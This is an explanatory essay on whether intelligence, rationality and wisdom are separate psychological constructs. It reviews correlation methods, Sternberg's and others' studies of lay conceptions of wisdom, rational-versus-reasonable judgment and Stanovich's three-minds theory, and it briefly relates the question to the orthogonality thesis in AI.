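# Intelligence, rationality and wisdom as separate psychological constructs, and what their separation implies for AI

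## The three concepts and how psychologists test whether two qualities are distinct

For more than forty years, psychologists have asked whether intelligence, rationality and wisdom are one quality or three, and so whether being very intelligent also makes a person rational and wise. People who study artificial intelligence similarly ask whether being able to solve very hard problems would also give a machine sensible goals.

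People tend to think of intelligence and rationality as a single quality. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* (2009) that they would otherwise be less surprised when clever people do foolish things. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for the failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. Anecdotes cannot show how common that failure is, since almost anyone can name both a clever fool and a clever person with excellent judgment. Measurement can do better, but intelligence, rationality and wisdom are harder to measure than height or weight because they are constructs, which cannot be observed directly. Researchers have to infer them from several measurements, and they can choose the wrong ones.

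### Working definitions

Intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is what tests of mental ability have in common. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, even very different ones, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (2021) ranks this among the most replicated findings in psychology. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind these positive correlations. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* (Ackerman, 2018) describes a hierarchy with g at the top and a set of broad abilities below it. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems, which testers usually assess with abstract reasoning and working-memory tasks. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and verbal skill a person has accumulated, and vocabulary tests are a typical measure of it.

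Rationality has two parts, instrumental and epistemic. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, call an action instrumentally rational if it is the best means to the person's goals, and a belief epistemically rational if it corresponds to the way the world is. People can learn about the world only through evidence, so in practice epistemic rationality means holding beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Someone who wants a secure retirement but spends their savings on lottery tickets is being instrumentally irrational. If they do it because they believe the winning numbers are due, they are being epistemically irrational too. Neither standard evaluates the goal itself. Philosophers and psychologists call a conception of rationality "thin" if it takes goals as given, and "broad" if it also evaluates goals and desires.

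A working definition of wisdom is good judgment about difficult and uncertain problems of living, including which ends are worth pursuing. A dictionary definition quoted in *The mediating role of college student psychological resilience* (2026) similarly calls it "soundness of judgement in the choice of means and ends". This is the most disputed of the three definitions. Some researchers treat wisdom as a kind of expert knowledge and others as a set of character traits, and the choice affects their results. Glück and Weststrate (2022) report in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* that different measures of wisdom tend to correlate at no more than .30, which is low for tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. Studies have variously found that wisdom rises with age, declines, peaks in midlife, dips in midlife, or is unrelated to age. Researchers also have no outside criterion,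 such as a group of people already known to be wise, for checking which measure is better.

Definitions can also settle whether two qualities are distinct before anyone collects data. *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* (2023) notes that David Wechsler, who devised widely used IQ tests, defined intelligence as a global capacity that includes the capacity "to think rationally". Jonathan Baron argued in a 1985 book, and again in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018), that intelligence consists of whatever general traits help people achieve their rational goals. On that view, open-mindedness is part of intelligence, and a clever but closed-minded person is less intelligent than their IQ score indicates. If intelligence is defined more narrowly as what ability tests measure, its relation to rationality remains open for study.

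### Reading a correlation

The main tool for that study is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, a researcher works out how far above or below average each person's two scores are, in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average), then multiplies each person's two results together and averages the products. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, each person stands exactly as high on one trait as on the other. At 0, a straight-line prediction of one score gets no help from the other. At −1, the ranking on one trait is the reverse of the ranking on the other.

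Squaring r gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of people's variation on one trait that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If r is .50, the shared variance is .25, so three quarters of the variation remains unexplained.

Suppose, for example, that scores for intelligence and rationality correlate at .50 and follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each set of scores forms a bell curve and the paired scores, plotted against each other, form an oval cloud. People two standard deviations above average in intelligence, an IQ of 130 on the usual scale, would then have an average rationality score one standard deviation above the mean (.50 × 2). As a group, they would be clearly more rational than most people, but they would stand out much less in rationality than in intelligence.

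Rationality scores within this group still vary, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), here √.75 or about .87, a formula that Lancaster University's *Conditional Distributions* derives. The population average is one standard deviation below the group's average, which equals 1/.87, or about 1.15, of these smaller standard deviations. About 12% of a bell curve lies more than 1.15 standard deviations below its average, so about one in eight of these highly intelligent people is less rational than the average person. The same share is two or more standard deviations above the population average in rationality as well. *The Regression Equation*, a page from a probability textbook, calculates that upper share as 12.4% for the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated at about .50 in data that the Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected.

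The same arithmetic for other correlations shows how quickly the exceptions disappear as r rises:

| Correlation (r) | Shared variance (r²) | Average on the second trait, for people two standard deviations up on the first | Share of them below average on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | at the average | 50% |
| .30 | .09 | 0.6 above | 26% |
| .50 | .25 | 1.0 above | 12% |
| .70 | .49 | 1.4 above | 2.5% |
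| .90 | .81 | 1.8 above | under 0.01% |

To judge whether clever but foolish people are common or rare, we therefore need to know roughly where the true correlation lies on this scale. Most of the methodological debate in the field is about this question.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A correlation between two tests is evidence about two qualities only if the tests measure those qualities. Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the standard framework for checking this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. It requires that different methods of measuring one trait correlate (convergent validity) and that measures of supposedly different traits do not correlate too highly (discriminant validity).

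Campbell and Fiske's classic case is social intelligence. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared subtests of social intelligence with subtests of mental alertness. In the part of the data that Campbell and Fiske rearranged, three social subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each correlated at .31 to .48 with the mental-alertness subtest that used a similar kind of task. For example, recognizing a person's mental state correlated more strongly with vocabulary (.47) than with sense of humor, another social subtest (.31). The data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension. A claim that rationality or wisdom is distinct from intelligence needs stronger evidence than this. *Overemphasized "g"* (2017) applies this standard to rationality, requiring that tests of thinking biases be reliable and correlate with one another before they count as evidence of a separate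 ability.

A test can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if its results are consistent, whether across its questions or on a second occasion, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, a questionnaire about how a person thought through a recent conflict, has an internal consistency above .90, yet *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of only .19 to .39 between that scale and other wisdom measures. The questionnaire therefore measures something consistently, but that something may not be wisdom. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) explains that psychologists call it a "jingle" fallacy when one name covers different qualities and a "jangle" fallacy when two names cover the same one. Research on wisdom clearly risks the jingle fallacy.

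Rönkkö and Cho (2022) reviewed practice in organizational research in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*. They found that researchers treat correlations above .90 as a sign that two measures are not distinct, treat those below .80 as unproblematic, and disagree about the range between. These figures apply after correction for measurement error, which can move a correlation from one range to another. Scores for grit and conscientiousness, for instance, correlated at .66 before correction and .84 after. Rönkkö and Cho regard the cutoffs as conventions that a good theoretical reason can override.

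### What pushes a correlation up or down

Unreliable tests make correlations look too small, because random error in the scores blurs whatever relation exists between the traits. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first described g, proposed a remedy that is still in use:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose an intelligence test has a reliability of .90 and a short rationality test only .40. The product of the two is .36, and its square root is .60. Dividing an observed correlation of .30 by .60 gives a corrected correlation of .50. In the table above, this correction lowers the share of highly intelligent people with below-average rationality from 26% to 12%. Critics can therefore attribute a low correlation entirely to poor tests, sometimes correctly.

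The formula can also give inaccurate results. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023), the true correlation was .80, but the corrected estimates ranged from .38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, attributes part of the problem to the reliabilities, which are themselves estimates. The usual margin of error is calculated as if they were exact, so it can be much too narrow.

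Correcting for low reliability also does not remove errors that are not random. Stanovich and Toplak give an example from questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own opinions. Several studies had found surprisingly strong negative correlations between this trait and religiosity, up to −.70. This was largely because some questions asked about revising a "belief", a word that religious respondents tended to associate with their faith. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation shrank from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak remark that correcting the −.70 for the low reliability of a short questionnaire might have brought it close to −1, as though being religious and being closed-minded were the same thing.

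Many recent studies use latent variables instead of Spearman's formula. A latent variable is a statistical estimate of what several tests share, with measurement error removed as far as the model allows. The best-known example is g, which typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021). Researchers still dispute whether g is a real capacity that causes good performance or only a summary of it, and the same doubt applies to a latent variable for rationality or wisdom. If a question on a rationality test also requires skills that an intelligence test measures, and the model does not account for this, the overlap inflates the estimated correlation between the two traits. In simulations by Rönkkö and Cho, where the true correlation was .70, one such question raised the estimate to .82 and two raised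 it to .89, which is enough to put two clearly different traits in the disputed zone.

Range restriction, by contrast, lowers a correlation because the people tested differ too little from one another in one of the traits. Psychologists often test university students, for example, who vary less in intelligence than the general population does. In the invented example, if a researcher tests only people at least one standard deviation above average in intelligence, the correlation drops from .50 to about .25. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the spread of scores in the sample with the spread in the population. If the sample's standard deviation is half the population's, the correction roughly doubles the correlation. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (2015) points out that the correction requires accurate figures for the right population, which are often missing.

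The last distortion comes from the instructions people receive. An intelligence test measures maximal performance, because people know they are being tested, work against the clock and try hard. A personality questionnaire asks about typical performance, meaning how people usually behave. Ackerman, following the psychometrician Lee Cronbach, lists this mismatch among the reasons correlations between intelligence and personality rarely exceed .20, even after correction for unreliability. Many wisdom measures are also questionnaires about typical performance, so a low correlation between one of them and an IQ test may mean that wisdom and intelligence differ, or only that people's maximal performance differs from their typical performance.

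Measuring two qualities by the same method can also make them correlate. In ratings of teachers that E. L. Thorndike examined in 1920, intelligence correlated at .63 with voice quality, presumably because raters who liked a teacher scored that teacher higher on everything.

### Three senses of "distinct"

Even a perfectly measured correlation answers only one of the questions that people have in mind when they ask whether two qualities are distinct. They may mean any of the following:

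1. The qualities differ in meaning, so that to call someone intelligent is not yet to call that person wise.
2. The qualities correlate imperfectly in some population, so that people who rank high on one do not always rank high on the other.
3. The qualities can exist without each other, so that a mind could have one and lack the other.

The correlation between two measures does not always show whether they measure different things. Rönkkö and Cho note that biological sex and gender identity differ in meaning, yet their correlation in a population can exceed .99. They also describe two thermometers, one that registers only temperatures above freezing and one that registers only temperatures below it. Each shows zero when the temperature is out of its range. Their readings correlate at only about .45, although both measure temperature.

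Correlations are just as poor a guide to whether one quality can exist without the other. Height and weight correlate imperfectly, but nobody has height without weight. In the invented example, the one in eight who fall below average in rationality still have some, just somewhat less than most people. In another of Rönkkö and Cho's cases, a sample of only blonde men and dark-haired women, sex and hair color correlate perfectly even though dark-haired men exist.

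One quality can also depend on another without the reverse being true. *The mediating role of college student psychological resilience* asserts that intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. If so, a brilliant person could lack wisdom, but every wise person would be intelligent. A single correlation coefficient could not show this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

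The dispute about machines is mainly about the third sense. The orthogonality thesis, for example, is the claim that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. It concerns which minds are possible, not how often each combination occurs. Psychologists' correlations come from people, who have similar brains and broadly similar childhoods, and who mostly live among others who object when they behave badly. A machine may share none of these conditions. A human correlation can support a prediction about machines only if researchers can explain why the qualities go together in people and show that the same cause would operate in the machine.

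## What people mean by intelligent, rational and wise

Researchers can find out whether intelligence, rationality and wisdom differ in meaning by asking people how they use the words. An implicit theory is the conception of a quality that people already hold and use when they judge others. (Elsewhere in psychology, the phrase often means a belief about whether intelligence can grow.) An explicit theory is a definition that a researcher proposes and then tests using people's performance or reports.

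Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, gave several reasons for studying implicit theories. In everyday life, people make most judgments of ability from conversations, letters of recommendation and second-hand remarks, and IQ tests don't measure how they do it. Researchers also base their definitions partly on conceptions they already hold. In 1985, no test of wisdom was accepted widely enough even to be disputed, so asking people what they meant by the word was a sensible place to start.

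Researchers study what people mean by these words in four main ways. They ask people to list what an intelligent or wise person does, rate how characteristic each behavior is of an ideal person, sort words or behaviors by similarity, or judge imaginary people from short descriptions. Lists capture what comes to mind first, whereas ratings also capture features that people accept but would not have mentioned.

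### Early studies of wisdom and intelligence

Clayton and Birren (1980) asked younger, middle-aged and older adults to rate how similar the words were in each of the 105 possible pairs from a set of fifteen. The set contained "wise", "aged", "myself" and twelve words that might describe a wise person, such as "experienced", "gentle", "introspective" and "intelligent". A technique called multidimensional scaling turns such ratings into a map on which similar words lie close together, and the researcher names the axes.

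Naming the axes takes interpretation, and accounts of this study differ. Ardelt (2017) reports in *Measuring Wisdom and Its Relation to Character and Virtues* that people saw wisdom as a combination of cognitive, reflective and affective qualities, with "intelligent" among the cognitive ones. Sternberg reports only two dimensions that were consistent across age groups, reflective and affective, and a hint of a third related to age. In both accounts, intelligence is at most one part of wisdom.

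*People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, a technical report by Sternberg and several colleagues (1980), examined what people mean by "intelligent." The team asked people in a college library, at a supermarket entrance and in a railroad station to list intelligent or unintelligent behaviors, which experts on intelligence and laypeople then rated. The version published in 1981 reported a factor analysis, a method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. The laypeople's ratings produced three factors, which were practical problem-solving ability, verbal ability and social competence, and the experts' ratings produced similar ones.

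Ordinary IQ tests do not measure social competence. *Intelligence* (Huitt, 2002) lists examples of it that include admitting mistakes, making fair judgments, thinking before speaking, having a social conscience and being on time for appointments. Most of these would describe a wise person equally well, and several appeared in Sternberg's later study of wisdom. Laypeople therefore use "intelligent" more broadly than testers do, and some of the qualities they add are also part of wisdom.

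### Comparing the ideals of intelligence and wisdom

The 1985 study was the first of these to study intelligence and wisdom together, and it also included creativity. In a preliminary study, Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to list behaviors characteristic of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their field. Only 97 of them (17%) replied. Seventeen adults from New Haven, Connecticut, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, did the same for people in general. Sternberg kept every behavior that came up at least twice, which left between 107 and 156 for each group.

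In the first experiment, new participants from the same five populations rated each behavior from 1 to 9, once for the ideally intelligent person, once for the creative one and once for the wise one. Sternberg averaged the ratings within each group and correlated the averages across behaviors.

| Group | Raters | Behaviors | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
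|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | 65 | 119 | .78 | .55 | .48 |
| Laypeople | 30 | 156 | .75 | .33 | .27 |
| Physics professors | 85 | 138 | .68 | .64 | .14 |
| Business professors | 70 | 131 | .51 | .29 | −.24 |
| Philosophy professors | 65 | 107 | .42 | .56 | .37 |

The correlation of .75 for laypeople means that the behaviors they considered typical of an intelligent person were mostly ones they also considered typical of a wise person. It shows how similar the two concepts are, not whether intelligent people tend to be wise, because it was calculated across behaviors rather than across people. Suppose people rated how well "brave", "physically fit", "calm under pressure" and a hundred other descriptions fit the ideal firefighter and the ideal police officer. The two sets of ratings would probably correlate very highly, yet hardly anyone is both a firefighter and a police officer.

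Raters don't seem to have simply given high marks to every attractive behavior. All three words are compliments, so creativity would then have correlated with wisdom about as strongly as intelligence did, but among laypeople the correlation was only .27. The choice of behaviors may still have inflated the correlation between intelligence and wisdom. The pool included behaviors that people had listed for creativity, such as being impulsive or building castles in the sky, which presumably fit neither the intelligent nor the wise ideal. Including many behaviors that score low on both would push the correlation up.

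The professors' results vary a good deal, and unreliable ratings don't explain why. Different halves of the philosophy group agreed closely on which behaviors were typical, and correcting for their disagreement raises the .42 only to about .44. Philosophers seem to separate the two ideals more sharply than laypeople do. To them, an intelligent person follows complex arguments, finds subtle mistakes in them and comes up with counterexamples. A wise person has balanced judgment, resists fads, cares about larger purposes and has a sense of justice. Physicists made a similar distinction between an intelligent physicist, who is good at mathematics, and a wise one, who can tell whether solving a problem is likely to produce important results. This view of wisdom is close to the working definition of wisdom as judgment that extends to which ends are worth pursuing. Still, each group rated its own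 list of behaviors, so differences between the lists may explain part of the gap between .42 and .78.

Between 32.5% and 42.5% of the professors Sternberg approached for this experiment replied. He considered this respectable for a mailed questionnaire but acknowledged that the respondents might be unrepresentative. For instance, philosophers interested in wisdom may have been more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

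#### Reasoning ability and sagacity

The second experiment examined what makes up each concept. Forty Yale students sorted the forty behaviors that laypeople had rated most characteristic of wisdom into piles of behaviors "likely to be found together" in a person. They did the same for intelligence and creativity. Nobody told them in advance what the behaviors in each set had in common.

The strongest dimension for wisdom had reasoning ability at one end and what Sternberg called sagacity at the other. Reasoning ability included having a logical mind, solving problems well and having a large store of information. Sagacity included showing concern for others, considering advice, being fair, listening well and not being afraid to admit a mistake. A second dimension had learning from ideas and surroundings at one end and judgment at the other. Judgment included taking the long view and knowing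 one's own limits.

Most of the behaviors at the practical problem-solving end of the strongest dimension for intelligence also appeared at the reasoning end of the strongest dimension for wisdom. Sternberg concluded that people see the wise person as having much the same analytical ability as the intelligent person, plus sagacity, which an intelligent person may lack. One of the shared behaviors was "Has rationality: ability to reason clearly", so participants apparently saw rationality as part of both intelligence and wisdom, though they were not asked about rationality separately.

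Sagacity and reasoning ability are both typical of the ideal wise person, yet they lie at opposite ends of a scale built from the students' judgments about which qualities go together in people. The students evidently thought that someone with one of these strengths would not necessarily have the other. If so, they regarded the complete wise person, who has both, as rather unusual.

#### Comparing people with the ideals

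Only the third experiment measured real people's abilities. Thirty adults from the New Haven area rated how well the behaviors described them, and Sternberg correlated each person's ratings with the laypeople's ratings for the ideal person. A higher correlation meant that the person's self-description was closer to the ideal. The same adults took two tests of cognitive ability and two of social intelligence.

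Resemblance to the intelligent ideal correlated at .48 with a nonverbal test of g, close to the .52 that the 1981 study had found with a verbal IQ test. Resemblance to the wise ideal had almost no correlation with the test of g (−.01), but it correlated with the two tests of social intelligence at .46 and .38, though the .38 was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Resemblance to the intelligent ideal also correlated with one of the social tests, at .43, as one might expect if laypeople consider social competence part of intelligence.

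A sample of thirty people is too small to show that wisdom, as laypeople understand it, is unrelated to g. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −.01 runs from about −.37 to .35, so the study could easily have missed a modest positive relation. That interval also overlaps the one for the correlation of .48, which runs from about .14 to .72. The wisdom score also comes from people's descriptions of themselves, and someone who thinks he is a good listener may be mistaken. Later researchers have measured the relation between the traits with larger samples and better instruments.

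#### Letters of recommendation

The fourth experiment tested whether people apply these ideals when they judge someone. Forty adults read 54 invented letters of recommendation, each four to six sentences long, and rated the intelligence, creativity and wisdom of the person described. One letter, for example, described Gerald as capable of high achievement, good at solving problems, able to grasp complex situations and respectful of well-presented ideas.

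Sternberg predicted the ratings well by averaging how characteristic the behaviors in each letter were of the three ideals. But ratings of intelligence and wisdom correlated at .94, compared with .69 for intelligence and creativity and .62 for creativity and wisdom. The .94 correlation is above the usual .90 cutoff, so these readers hardly distinguished intelligence from wisdom.

This time the correlation is across imaginary people, whose traits Sternberg chose. If he had written more letters about brilliant people who never take advice, the correlation would probably have been lower. The letters also left a lot out. There is nothing in Gerald's letter about whether he listens to anyone or cares about other people, so a reader asked to rate his wisdom has little to go on except his intellect. The .94 therefore does not estimate how often clever people are wise, but it does suggest that people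 who know only that someone is clever tend to assume that the person is also wise. That would help explain why people are surprised when clever people do foolish things.

### Other ways of asking about wisdom

A Canadian project from the same period reached a different conclusion about how close the concepts are. For *A psychological analysis of the concept of wisdom* (1983), Holliday asked groups of young, middle-aged and elderly adults to describe wise people, intelligent people and several other types, then checked how far the descriptions overlapped. He found wisdom "largely independent of other competency descriptors". The best-known version of this research is Holliday and Chandler's 1986 publication. According to Ardelt, they drew 79 attributes of wise people from the descriptions and grouped them into five factors: exceptional understanding, judgment and communication skills, general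 competencies, interpersonal skills, and social unobtrusiveness.

The method may explain much of the disagreement with Sternberg. People asked to describe someone wise will naturally mention what sets wise people apart, and "solves problems well" may not make the list. They will probably still agree with that description if asked to rate it. The two concepts can therefore share most of their content even if different features come to mind first. Holliday also gave 38 young adults a recognition-memory test and found that their idea of a wise person influenced their memory, so the concept affects how people process information even when they aren't asked to define it.

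In *The wisdom of experience*, Glück, Bluck and colleagues (2005) asked 92 people in Berlin, aged 15 to 70, to recall situations in which they had said, done or thought something wise. Six could not think of any. The other 86 mostly described showing empathy or support, asserting themselves and standing by their goals, or drawing on knowledge and being flexible. Which of these they described varied with age. In a second study, with 51 middle-aged and older adults, empathy and support dominated at all ages. Logical reasoning is central to the ideal wise person in Sternberg's ratings, but it does not form a separate category in these stories. Perhaps people take it for granted, or the situations in which they feel wise seldom require much of it.

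Averages can also hide disagreement among laypeople. Glück and Bluck, whose research Ardelt summarizes, found that some people see wisdom mainly as thought and reflection, while others give compassion equal weight. If a sample contains both groups, its average may describe a view that few of its members hold.

### Wisdom across cultures

Nearly all the participants so far were North American or European. Studies elsewhere have often found more emphasis on how a wise person treats others. In research by Takahashi and Bordia that Ardelt reviews, American and Australian students considered "wise" most similar to "experienced" and "knowledgeable", whereas Indian and Japanese students placed it closer to "discreet". Yang asked Taiwanese adults to rate 100 attributes and found a component of modesty and unobtrusiveness, alongside knowledge, openness and compassion.

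*Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison, a survey of about 2,700 people, including Meitei speakers in India and Zulu speakers in South Africa. Participants imagined various people facing a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer: a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, people aged 12, 45 and 75, and themselves. Each participant compared one of these with the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, and then rated how wise everyone was.

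Two dimensions, reflective orientation and socio-emotional awareness, accounted for the comparisons in every region. Reflective orientation covers logical thinking, thinking before acting, controlling emotions and applying past experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers caring about others' feelings, paying attention to their perspectives and recognizing that one might be wrong. The researchers had expected cultures to differ much more.

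Both dimensions correlated with higher ratings of wisdom, reflective orientation more strongly (.47) than socio-emotional awareness (.23). When Rudnev and colleagues entered both in one model, the contribution of socio-emotional awareness became slightly negative. Participants tended to see reflective people as caring too (the two dimensions correlated at .69), so even if caring had no bearing of its own on perceived wisdom, it would still correlate with it at about .47 × .69, or .32. The actual correlation was only .23, which means that of two equally reflective people, participants generally considered the more caring one a little less wise. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, although they saw the two as similarly reflective and the teacher as more caring.

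The exception was highly reflective people, for whom more socio-emotional awareness went with slightly higher ratings. Participants gave their highest ratings only to people they saw as strong on both dimensions. Rudnev and colleagues conclude that reflection seems to be necessary for being seen as wise, and that care adds something only when a person is already seen as reflective. Their model shows a statistical pattern rather than a strict requirement, and the negative effect of caring was not significant in North America, South America or Morocco.

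The .69 correlation calls for the same caution as the .94 from the letters, because it describes how people see a small set of characters. A generally favorable impression of a character would raise its scores on both dimensions. The correlation also ranged from .33 in Morocco to .88 in India, so people distinguished the two dimensions much more in some places than in others.

It is debatable how much the study shows about culture. It used convenience samples, and those from Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru consisted of university students. The researchers chose the 19 characteristics in advance, largely from existing models of wisdom, and they concede that a standard questionnaire may have made the answers look more alike. A community that thinks of wisdom mainly as discretion, for example, would have had trouble expressing that. The safest reading is that people in many places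 recognize both a reflective and a social side to wisdom, while the older studies remain reasonable evidence that they do not all weigh the two equally.

### "Rational" and "reasonable"

Rationality appears in these studies only as a behavior or as part of a dimension. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) studied the word "rational" directly by comparing it with "reasonable", which many people might consider a synonym.

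In one survey, 239 online workers wrote down the first three characteristics that came to mind for a "rational" person and for a "reasonable" person. Each word was among the most common descriptions of the other kind of person, and the workers described both kinds as thoughtful, calm and intelligent. But they saw rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair. In a second survey, participants expected a rational person to search through all the options for the best one and a reasonable person to be more willing to settle for an acceptable one.

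Ordinary writing shows a similar difference. The team took the 100 nouns that most often follow "reasonable" and the 100 that most often follow "rational" in more than five billion words of online news. Coders classified 40% of the nouns after "reasonable" as concerning circumstances or other people (such as "precaution"), compared with 4% of those after "rational". Books in Spanish and Portuguese and texts in Russian followed the same pattern. In US Supreme Court opinions the contrast was weaker, at 72% for "reasonable" and 43% for "rational", and the coders agreed with one another less.

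The researchers also used economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable person to give 7 to 20% more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational person to. The words also had a small effect on behavior. People who had just recalled a reasonable action of their own offered $4.28 on average in a Dictator Game, compared with $3.96 for people who had recalled a rational one.

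People do, however, distinguish being reasonable from being nice. In a repeated game, participants thought it both rational and reasonable, but not kind, to stop cooperating with someone who had betrayed them. They also used the two standards strategically, generally preferring a rational agent to act on their own behalf and a reasonable one to represent the other side.

To see whether only educated Westerners make the distinction, Grossmann and colleagues repeated parts of the research in Pakistan with bank employees, street merchants and villagers who lived mostly by barter. All three groups expected more generosity from a reasonable person than from a rational one, although the difference among bank employees was too small to rule out chance. Participants with more education distinguished the two less, which counts against the idea that people learn the distinction in economics courses.

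*The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, a preprint on four studies with 2,130 English speakers and 697 Mandarin speakers, suggests that the distinction between rational and reasonable extends beyond generosity. Participants preferred rational judgment for well-defined tasks with rules to follow and reasonable judgment for ill-defined tasks that call for interpretation. Even when people sorted objects that had nothing to do with social life, asking them for a rational or a reasonable decision influenced whether they relied on a rule or on overall resemblance.

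The lay idea of rationality is fairly close to instrumental rationality, but laypeople also see the rational person as more selfish than the reasonable one. Under the psychologists' definition, which doesn't require selfishness, someone who wants to help strangers and gives away all $10 is perfectly rational.

People associate fairness, attention to circumstances and consideration for others more with being reasonable than with being rational. These qualities resemble the sagacity in Sternberg's study, but none of these experiments compared "reasonable" with "wise" directly, so the resemblance remains a conjecture. If it is correct, ordinary speakers already have separate words for pursuing a goal efficiently and for balancing that goal against other people's claims.

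### Whether usage can settle what a quality is

These findings support the claim that the three words differ in meaning, but they do not settle what the qualities themselves are like. People once called whales fish, and a survey of their usage would have recorded that belief accurately even though it was false. Sternberg likewise argues that people's notions of a psychological quality can be wrong, too narrow or too broad, so researchers have to check them against performance. His evidence also came from American adults at one point in time, and he warned that conceptions may change over the years and differ between cultures. *Human abilities* notes, for instance, that many cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed as a mark of intelligence, and that some distrust work done very quickly.

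The philosopher Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, offers a reason to expect such variation. On his account, when people call someone intelligent in everyday speech, they mean that the person is comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker considers worth solving. Two communities that value different problems could then disagree about who is intelligent without either making a factual error. If Curry is right, everyday talk of intelligence already includes the speaker's judgment about which problems matter, whereas in an IQ test the designer makes that judgment. Many people would consider such judgments a matter of wisdom.

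Ordinary usage probably deserves more weight in defining wisdom than in defining intelligence. Testers can leave punctuality and social conscience out of their definition of intelligence because the remaining abilities correlate with one another, and testers can study those abilities under any name. Wisdom researchers have no comparably solid cluster of test scores. If they define wisdom in a way that ordinary speakers would not recognize, they may still measure something real and useful, but they lose their main reason for calling it wisdom.

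## Stanovich's theory of why intelligence is not rationality

Stanovich uses a theory of how the mind is organized to explain why intelligence and rationality don't always go together. On his account, intelligence tests measure how well one part of the mind works, whereas rationality depends on the whole mind. Laypeople expect cleverness and good sense to go together because they think of both intelligent and wise people as clear reasoners.

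### The three minds

Stanovich starts from a distinction many psychologists make between two types of thinking. Type 1 processes run automatically when something triggers them, as when a person recognizes a friend's face or a practiced driver brakes. Type 2 processes use working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information, and let people reason about hypothetical situations. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define the two types by these features alone. Type 1 thinking is usually faster and less conscious, but they don't consider speed or consciousness essential to the distinction.

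Stanovich then divides Type 2 thinking into two levels, which makes three with Type 1. He calls them "minds", after a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but they are levels of control in one brain.

The autonomous mind produces Type 1 responses. It covers many unrelated systems, including emotional reactions, conditioned habits and skills that no longer need attention. In the interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich stresses that the vast majority of these responses are rational.

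The algorithmic mind is the capacity to suspend an automatic response and simulate alternatives. Its essential operation is cognitive decoupling, keeping an imagined situation separate from one's picture of the real one. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to do this, and so does a chess player who thinks three moves ahead without forgetting where the pieces are. Decoupling takes effort, and Stanovich conjectures that fluid intelligence tests mainly measure the ability to sustain it.

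The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions. The dispositions are habits such as gathering information before making up one's mind, looking for other points of view and considering future consequences. They determine when a person uses the algorithmic mind. If an automatic response needs overriding, the reflective mind starts the override and the algorithmic mind carries it out. Someone with a powerful algorithmic mind may therefore still seldom use it when it matters.

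Intelligence tests measure maximal performance, so they involve the reflective mind very little. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich (2020) contrasts them with tests of rational thinking, which don't indicate that a problem needs effort and often prompt an intuitive but wrong answer.

Evans and Stanovich apply the word "rational" only to whole persons, not to any one level of the mind, because a part of the brain, such as the system that recognizes faces, can be efficient or inefficient but not rational or irrational. Stanovich expects intelligence and rationality to correlate because a rational response often requires decoupling, but only imperfectly, because it also requires suitable dispositions and knowledge.

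Some of the evidence for two types of thinking comes from experiments that interfere with one of them. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. In one argument, no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion does not follow, but 71% of participants accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that ended with "some millionaires are not rich people". Later experimenters made people hurry or gave them a second task that burdened their memory. People's answers then depended even more on whether they found the conclusion believable. If the interference had only made the problems harder, they should have guessed more instead.

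The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so a single theory can explain them. Evans and Stanovich answer that two different mechanisms could both follow rules. This dispute has limited bearing on the separation of intelligence from rationality, which depends mainly on the difference between having a capacity and being disposed to use it. That difference would remain even if fast and slow thinking differed only in degree.

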